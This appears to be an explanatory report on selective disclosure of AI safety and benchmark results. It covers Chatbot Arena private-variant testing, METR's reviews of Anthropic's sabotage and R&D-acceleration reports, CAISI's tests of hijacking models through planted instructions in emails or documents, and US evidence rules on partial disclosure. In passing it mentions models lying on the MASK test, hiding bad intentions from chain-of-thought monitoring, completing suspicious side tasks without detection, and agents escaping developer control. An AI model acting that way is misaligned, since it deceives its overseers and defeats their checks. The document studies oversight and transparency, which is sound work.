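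The results break down into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure. In 96.5% of these, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing, such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary from run to run. For the 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6%. This matters for safety scores too, because without the settings, an outsider who gets a worse result cannot show that the developer's figure was lucky or selective.

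For 98.2% of the pairings of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. These differences do not necessarily mean that any score was misleading, because the threshold does not account for chance variation and the organisations may have used different prompts or tools. But a single published score is often a poor guide to the score another tester will get.

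Developers were the sole source of scores much less often on safety benchmarks (0.8%) than on tests of AI agents (15.1%). The low figure for safety benchmarks is encouraging, but it covers public benchmarks that anyone can run. The tests that matter most for selective disclosure are often those a developer builds in-house and runs on a model version nobody else can use. The collection also overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. Because it relies on databases and leaderboards, it may count a test setting as missing when the developer reported it deep inside a PDF.

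Such audits also go out of date quickly. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found most of the industry "far behind on basic transparency". It was published in December but covered evidence only up to November 8, so it missed new models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Late and borrowed safety reports

A safety report can also come out too late or describe an older model. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety policy commits the company to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

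Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations of Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had run further safety tests and that these showed the launch was safe. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that for seven days the public had only the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro.

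That inference is plausible but unproven. Google's second answer is more useful here because it removes the usual doubt about whether a result exists. Google had tested the updated system and shared its conclusion but not the results. The results may well have been good, in which case Google had little to lose by publishing them with the launch.

The delay was shorter than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro's card in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card. None of these cases shows that a developer was hiding a bad result. Late reports still do harm, because customers and journalists are most attentive during launch week, when they find either no results or the results for a different model.

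Gallagher also describes two cases in which the adverse information was disclosed. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, as highly capable in cybersecurity. In the introduction to its safety report, the company stated that it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, it acknowledged that these measures may not appear to meet the standard in its own policy. OpenAI argued that the policy was ambiguous and required the safeguards in question only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. An auditor using a checklist would credit the report with disclosing the problem, but someone who read only the introduction would have missed it.

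The other case involves xAI, whose policy ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the policy, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Because that score is so close to the limit, it would be useful to know how many times xAI ran the test. But xAI did publish the damaging score for Grok Code Fast 1, which a more secretive company would have left out, and critics could hold xAI to its policy only because it published that score.

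Pressure can also affect a result before anyone writes it up. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result, but an auditor could not check that from the finished report.

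### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-measured case of selective reporting in AI concerns how well chatbots please their users, not how safe they are. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method in which the gap between two scores gives the chance that one competitor beats the other. If one model leads another by d points, its chance of winning a vote is:

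1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points on the leaderboard means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 52%. Developers advertise their positions, and the press reports them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million contests between models on Chatbot Arena, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025, and used the anonymous models' answers about their identity to work out who had made them. They found that developers could test several private versions of a model at once, see how each scored, and publish only one on the leaderboard.

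Meta had 27 private versions on the main site shortly before it launched Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main site, the small company Reka had one, and university laboratories had none. These counts are probably underestimates, since the researchers watched for only three months and did not cover every leaderboard on the site.

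It is harder to establish how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the best score as the number of versions grew. Their summary of the findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. By the usual calculation for the best of several draws, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and only about 27 to produce the second. The gain therefore depends on how much the versions' scores vary, which the researchers had to assume.

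"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a live experiment on Chatbot Arena. The researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. A developer could have gained several places by publishing only the higher score in each pair, even though the difference between the identical copies was due to chance.

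In its reply, Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread and was unrelated to real scores on the site. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality.

Arena is right about the simulation, and right that new votes will pull down the score of a version that won its place by luck. But the overlapping margins are no defense against the criticism, because a developer that picks the best of several scores benefits from that random variation. New votes also do not remove real differences between versions. A developer with 27 versions can find the one whose style voters like best, and that version will keep its high score. Arena regards this as a service, because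 it believes a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that a weaker family of models can then outrank a stronger one whose developer entered only one version.

The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for, and that larger companies entered more because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Arena was defending its own product, and many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, a connection they disclose.

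Arena first responded in a tweet that "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the tweet didn't address the main point, that developers could choose their best-scoring model and leave the other scores unpublished. The tweet also seemed inconsistent with Arena's handling of Llama 4. Meta had reached second place in April 2025 with an experimental version tuned for conversation, but the version it released ranked 32nd when it was added to the leaderboard.

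Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private versions a developer can test, suggesting a limit of three at a time. Arena instead planned to state that all developers may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would also label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after release. A developer that tested ten private versions would get no label, and readers would still not see the scores of the losing versions.

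This shows that developers will test many versions and publish one score when a good score is valuable and the rules allow it. It does not show that Meta or any other developer picks the best of several safety results. Outsiders could count Meta's versions only because the anonymous models appeared on a public website. If a developer repeats a safety test on its own computers, outsiders cannot count the attempts this way.

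### When outsiders run the test

A developer gains less from omitting a result if someone else can measure the same thing. The Chinese company Z.ai had reported no results on agent security for its model GLM-5.2, so the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how often an attacker could hijack the model by planting instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each kind of attack, CAISI used one set of scenarios to choose the most effective of 31 public methods and another to measure its success rate, so that a method that did well by chance on the first set would not inflate the final figure. Developers could use separate sets in the same way when they choose among prompts or versions.

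A developer can still leave such a subject out of its own documents, but customers can find the result elsewhere. This protects customers only on the subjects that outsiders test. A hijacking rate, for instance, does not measure whether a model will help with biological weapons. Outsiders can also usually test only the models that developers let them use. Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because developers gave them nothing else. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed, published findings on four leading models without naming them, so customers could not tell which developer's safeguards had failed.

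Outside testers can narrow their own reporting too. In April 2024, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute, published a broad safety benchmark that included models' "appeal for power". Its May 2025 update reported only hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. For 2026, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for tests in June and July and said it would then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If registration is voluntary, a company that expects to do badly can choose not to register.

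## Cases in which outsiders saw the private evidence

An auditor who has only the published documents can find a gap but usually cannot explain it. In a few cases, outsiders have seen a developer's private evidence and published a comparison with the public version. Most of these comparisons come from METR, a non-profit evaluator that began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025.

These cases can show that gaps between developers' private and public records occur and how they arise, but not how often they occur, because developers decide who sees their records and when. The cases also make Anthropic look worse than companies that give outsiders no access, because reviewers have more to criticise when a developer shares more.

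### Two reviews of sabotage risk

In a pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft and the version with its planned redactions. The team also saw an internal critique of the report and samples of test data, and could ask staff questions.

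METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model. One concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep those intentions but learn not to write them down, so innocent-looking reasoning becomes weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

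Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic knew its first answer was wrong. But without an outsider who could ask follow-up questions, Anthropic might have published a report that was too reassuring on this point. METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR judged the redactions by how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the public lost more than the company gained, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment covered how much more computing power Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that these details should stay private but asked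 for a summary, and Anthropic added a note to the public report saying it had shared them with METR.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could check METR's review before publication. It changed nothing, and METR agreed that the risk was very low.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought all five cuts were defensible, though it believed Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

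Anthropic also told METR things in private correspondence that it had never put in the report. Unlike redactions, these omissions were invisible to readers, and METR did not review whether the report should have included this information. For example, Anthropic had scanned its models' training tasks for anything that might reward seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, though a basic human check of those tasks had found nothing more worrying than in the rest.

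Another omission made the model look more dangerous than it probably was. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The company told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was likely lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the result, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

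Anthropic had the right to veto the entire March review, but it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. The only redaction was METR's rewording of one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. METR wrote that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

METR published two versions of this review, one of Anthropic's draft from February 11 and one of a revised draft from March 3. METR removed two significant criticisms and six minor ones from the second version because Anthropic had changed its report. METR recommends that readers use the earlier version. If it had published only the later one, readers would not have known how much the review had improved the report.

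### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

METR's next review, in May 2026, concerned whether Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research, particularly AI research. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that those tests could no longer rule this out. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, in which the key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

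Anthropic wrote in its published summary that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It had already disclosed in the system card that five of the 16 participants did not initially choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

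According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic then told the reviewers privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic believed that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees thought the model unlikely to meet the threshold and one had not answered.

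One answer in 16 is a small error, and the respondent may well have misunderstood the question. But "none" is a stronger claim than "15 out of 15, with one blank", especially when the blank came from someone whose first answer was unfavourable. Readers of the public report could not have found the error, because the evidence of it was only in the private correspondence.

The rest of the survey had larger problems. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance", so all 16 could have put the chance at 40% and the result would still have looked unanimous. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could catch employees who had mistakenly overestimated the risk but not those who had underestimated it. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

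METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, and that on that evidence alone it would likely have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR accepted the conclusion because by then it had its own test results, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. A reviewer's agreement with a developer's conclusion therefore doesn't show that the developer's report adequately supports it.

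Anthropic again had a veto but did not use it or redact anything. METR expected the company to correct the count and published a second version of the review on that assumption.

### Who controls the reviewer's text

On September 1, 2026, METR published its summary of tests on another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft for Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic "had the opportunity to review and edit the text" before METR approved it. METR disclosed this at the top of its page. It also said it had relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

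In October, METR also reviewed the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the review "relatively lightweight" because it was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not change any of its conclusions.

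An unused veto is weak evidence that the developer would never use it, because the public sees only the reviews that were published. A veto can also influence a review without being used, if reviewers soften a criticism to avoid one. METR says this did not happen to its conclusions, and its May review was blunt enough to make that believable, but readers still have to rely on METR's word.

### The August 2026 report in two versions

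The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because if models help build their successors faster, people have less time to test each new model and repair its safeguards.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version, which METR had read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

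Anthropic's public sentence agreed with its central estimate, so it was not false. But readers could not tell whether the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 1.97, or that the company thought a figure above two was plausible. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast. This was a fair reading of the public sentence, but it gave readers a poor idea of what the private one said. The public sentence comes close to being a half-truth, a statement that is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out.

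Anthropic's motive is harder to judge. It also left out its view that the estimate was probably too high, which would have reassured readers. Faster research raises safety concerns but appeals to investors, so a company about to file for a stock market listing had a reason to round up. A difference between the two versions could also matter under securities law. Someone may have just shortened a complicated paragraph. Secrecy is a poor explanation, because competitors could not have used "close to two, and possibly above it."

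METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on November 5, almost twelve weeks after the public report.

Anthropic volunteered worse news in the August report, so it would be wrong to treat the report as concealment. The company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low, and revealed a powerful model that it did not plan to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that the company also disclosed. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons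 did not cover contractors' conversations. Most press coverage led with the misalignment rating and missed the lapse.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had volunteered so much alarming information. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he added the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders could test that presumption only for the sections where one of them had seen the private evidence.

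### The November 2026 assessment

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, outside evaluators would see this material and publish their conclusions with evidence.

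The first large test of this approach was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's only compensation was free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

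Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations, according to Brinsa. METR saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. The main published evidence is a composite score from many benchmarks, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny notes that other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4 times.

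METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall rate had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. So METR's estimate does not refute Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic was estimating how much faster research was with AI than without it, while METR was comparing two periods when staff had some help from AI in both.

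Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and METR reports that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden material included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

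Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". After the assessment came out, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, wrote publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

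METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic withdrew from this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, and the public knows this only because METR disclosed it. Anthropic may have withdrawn because the answer would have been unfavourable or because the check took too much staff time, but readers cannot tell which from METR's disclosure.

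METR disclosed two weaknesses of its own. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient about redactions, which are what readers most need it to judge.

### Confidentiality or selective disclosure

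There is a good case that the November redactions were legitimate. Estimates of algorithmic progress are valuable to competitors, and publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk. Anthropic also let METR publish its main conclusions, which were unfavorable on safety and so were the kind of result that selective disclosure would hide.

An objection to this arrangement is that the company chose what to redact, on grounds broad enough to cover almost anything about its research. Nobody outside can tell whether a party with less at stake would have made the same redactions. The redacted evidence may also have been more alarming than the published part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it had a stronger argument than the benchmark scores but was not allowed to make it. METR itself was more careful, and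 wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The November redactions look mostly like justified confidentiality, because readers knew that evidence was missing, what kind it was and that the conclusions depended on it. Anthropic's wording in August looks more like selective disclosure, because Anthropic replaced an uncertain estimate with a confident phrase without telling readers that a fuller version of that point existed. The dropped check on computing power falls somewhere in between.

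A marked redaction still leaves readers dependent on the evaluator. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that this dependence is a poor basis for safety standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks outsiders should not also have to trust evaluators' scientific judgment. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell a good investigation from a poor one, and developers find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Other companies can also learn what works from the published details, which competitors find legally and socially difficult to share in private.

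Cotra concedes that full transparency is impossible, because evaluators have limited time and companies have trade secrets to protect. Her example of a good attempt is the investigation METR published in August 2026 of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR explained its methods but did not publish its prompts or code, and Cotra believes that a careful reader could interpret the events about as well as she could. An account of one incident probably relies on fewer trade secrets than a measurement of how fast a company is improving its models, so the November assessment was a harder case.

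One workaround is to show the evidence to someone with more authority than an evaluator. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the assessment and would accept the redactions as a condition of it, but suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Others would give evaluators stronger rights to publish.

### Four developers at once

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might escape their developers' control. METR tested internal models with access to their chains of thought and reviewed non-public evidence.

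METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but they "had no editorial control" over the rest. METR stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers were therefore better off than with the November assessment, which was missing the most informative evidence. But this report's questions were also broader, and METR could often answer them without describing how a company trains its models.

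Participants could reportedly also leave the exercise without public notice, so a company could read a damaging private report, withdraw, and never appear in the public one. Readers who see four companies named cannot tell whether a fifth withdrew. The private versions on Chatbot Arena posed the same problem. There is no evidence that any company left, and the option to leave quietly may have persuaded cautious companies to join a pilot. Still, the favourable parts of the report describe only companies willing to stay until publication.

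Access can also end before an investigation starts. Britain's AI Security Institute has reportedly lost access to some new models. An institute in that position can still test a model once it is on sale, but it can no longer compare a developer's claims at launch with its own results.

### Incidents and dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI published accounts of six incidents involving its own systems. No reviewer had to extract them, which is evidence that a developer will sometimes volunteer adverse information. Silence harms a developer more when outsiders already know that something has gone wrong, and this may have encouraged OpenAI to publish. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident had come out the month before, and Cotra describes a recent "wave of misalignment incidents" after which both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

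The six incidents are hard to interpret without knowing how many OpenAI recorded, just as the best test run is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs there were. If OpenAI had recorded 60, it could have chosen the six that were easiest to explain. Readers cannot tell from the published accounts whether it did, but someone with access to the internal log could quickly find out.

Employees are the most likely to know what a published account leaves out. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling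 sensitive information.

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know, and a company can enforce such a rule without meaning to hide a result. Outsiders would have to see the messages and the policy to judge whether the dismissals were fair. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. That would do the most damage when a result was never written down, because an evaluator could then learn of it only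 from someone who was there.

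## Court decisions on showing part of a record

An evaluator such as METR sees only what a developer agrees to show it, but a court can order a company to hand over its records. Judges have long dealt with people who quote only the parts of a document that help them, and American courts have rules on when someone who has shown part of a record must show more of it. Few of these rules apply directly to a system card, but they show how judges decide which missing parts matter.

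### The rule of completeness

When one side in an American federal trial presents part of a statement, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, known as the rule of completeness, lets the other side immediately introduce more of it. The current text, in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), covers the rest of that statement and separate statements, if fairness requires the court to consider them together. The other side can introduce an omitted passage only if it would correct a false impression that the part already shown creates.

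The Supreme Court's *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988) is an example. A Navy training plane crashed in Alabama in July 1982, killing the instructor, Barbara Ann Rainey, and her student. Their surviving spouses sued the companies that had built and serviced the plane. The spouses blamed a loss of engine power, known as rollback, while the companies blamed the pilots. Some months after the crash, Rainey's husband John, also a Navy flight instructor, sent the Navy's investigator a detailed letter arguing that rollback was the most probable cause.

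At the trial, the companies' lawyer called John Rainey as a witness and asked whether he had written in his letter that his wife had tried to cancel the flight, partly because her student was tired, and that one of the pilots had turned abruptly when another plane came into view. Rainey agreed that he had written both. His own lawyer then asked whether the same letter had named rollback as the most probable cause. The judge stopped the question because it asked for an opinion, and the jury found for the companies.

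The jury had heard nothing false about the letter, but jurors could have concluded that Rainey did not believe in engine failure when he wrote it and had invented the theory for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have allowed the question. It did not decide whether Rule 106 applied, because the ordinary rules on relevance were enough. The Court reasoned that if only another part of a document can prevent a distortion, that part is automatically relevant. Two of the nine justices dissented on this point because they thought Rainey's lawyer had not made the argument clearly enough at trial.

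The jury also did not see part of the Navy's report. The trial judge admitted the investigator's conclusion that the most probable cause was the pilots' failure to keep the proper interval from other aircraft, but left out the preceding paragraph, in which the investigator wrote that rollback was still possible. The Supreme Court found no explanation for this in the record and noted that Rainey's side had never objected. The rule of completeness depends on an opponent who knows what is missing and asks for it, but readers of a system card seldom know what has been left out and have no right to ask for it.

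An amendment in December 2023 strengthened the rule. Before then, some courts had let a party quote part of a statement and then exclude the rest as hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. The drafting committee's note, reprinted in Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello's *Evidence* (2023), gives the example of a murder defendant who admitted owning the weapon but said in the same statement that he had sold it months earlier. If the prosecution presents only the first part, the defendant can now bring in the second, and the jury can treat it as evidence that the sale took place. The amendment also extended the rule to unrecorded statements, although a party using one must first prove that somebody made it.

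The committee added that an omitted statement does not qualify merely because it contradicts the one already presented. For example, if a suspect denies a crime and later confesses, the prosecution can usually quote the confession without the denial.

The same distinction would work for safety results. Suppose a developer tells a court that 3% of attacks got past its safeguards, but its log shows three rounds of testing with rates of 9%, 14% and 3%. Fairness would require disclosing the first two rounds, because the single figure suggests that 3% is the normal rate. It would not require disclosing a poor score on a separate test of whether the model can copy itself, even though that score also makes the model look less safe. An opponent could still ask for the self-copying score, but would have to show that it was relevant in its own right.

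### The same test for privileged records

A company can refuse to hand over some relevant records. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for a trial or in anticipation of a lawsuit. A company that reveals privileged material normally waives the protection for that material. It may also lose protection for related material that it kept back, which is called subject-matter waiver.

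Congress enacted Rule 502 in 2008, partly to settle when this happens. The U.S. Code's *Rule 502* sets three conditions in its first part, 502(a), which applies to disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. The waiver reaches undisclosed material only if all three hold:

1. The waiver is intentional. A company that sends the wrong file by mistake does not lose protection for the rest of the folder.
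2. The disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject.
3. The two "ought in fairness to be considered together".

The drafters took the words "ought in fairness" from Rule 106 because both rules apply the same principle that a party that presents evidence selectively and misleadingly gives its opponent the right to present a fuller version. They expected subject-matter waiver to be unusual.

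Subject matter waiver used to be a much greater danger. According to McGuireWoods (2012), an American law firm, some courts applied it so broadly that even an accidental disclosure opened other communications on the same subject to disclosure. Companies therefore paid lawyers to check every document before handing anything over, and a case could involve millions. Bloomberg Law's *The Demise of Subject Matter Waiver* describes the risk under the new rule as generally remote, and finds that it comes mostly from litigants' own tactical disclosures.

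Suppose a developer's lawyers commission two reports on whether a model's filters stop requests for help with biological weapons. The first finds that they do, but the second, two months later, finds a way around them. The developer deliberately gives the first report to a federal agency and keeps the second. The first two conditions are met because the disclosure was deliberate and both reports cover the same subject. The third depends on how the developer uses the first report. If the developer relies on it in court to argue that the filters worked, a judge would probably order the developer to produce the second. If the first report plays no part in the case, its disclosure has not put the opponent at a disadvantage, and the second would probably stay privileged.

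### Sword and shield

Judges often say that a party may not use privilege as both a sword and a shield. A company cannot rely on what its lawyers found and then claim privilege when the other side asks to see the findings. In *Hunt v. Blackburn* (1888), the Supreme Court held that a client who testifies about her conversations with her lawyer cannot stop the lawyer from testifying about them too.

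Its main limit comes from *In Re Claus Von Bulow* (1987), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. A jury convicted Claus von Bulow in 1982 of trying to murder his wife with insulin. He won his appeal, and a second jury acquitted him in 1985. His appeal lawyer, Alan Dershowitz, then published a book about the case that described some of their confidential conversations. Von Bulow encouraged the book and helped promote it on television and radio. His wife's children from an earlier marriage, who were suing him on her behalf, asked for the rest of the conversations.

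The district judge agreed with them. He reasoned that people now argue major cases before the public as well as in court, and that von Bulow should not use privileged conversations to argue his case in public while invoking privilege to withhold them in court. He ordered von Bulow to reveal the rest of four conversations that the book had quoted, his other discussions with Dershowitz on 13 subjects, and his discussions with his other defence lawyers on the same subjects.

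The appeals court overturned the order. It held that von Bulow had waived privilege only for what the book revealed. The judges accepted that public disclosures may be "one-sided" or "misleading", but thought they created no legal prejudice as long as they stayed outside the courtroom. Subject-matter waiver exists to keep partial disclosure from misleading the opponent and the court, and the book had not yet done that in the lawsuit. In a footnote, the judges left the district court free to reconsider if von Bulow's claim of privilege later proved misleading or prejudicial at trial.

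Most courts have since adopted this approach, according to McGuireWoods. In *O'Kinsky v. Perrone* (2012), for example, a Pennsylvania federal court applied it to a plaintiff who had revealed a privileged communication months before the lawsuit began.

AI developers make most of their safety claims outside court, in system cards, blog posts and interviews. Under the von Bulow approach, a developer could publish a flattering extract from a privileged test report, however misleading, and keep the rest privileged unless it later relied on the report in a lawsuit. Rule 502(a) does not change this, because it applies only to disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, not to a system card posted on a website.

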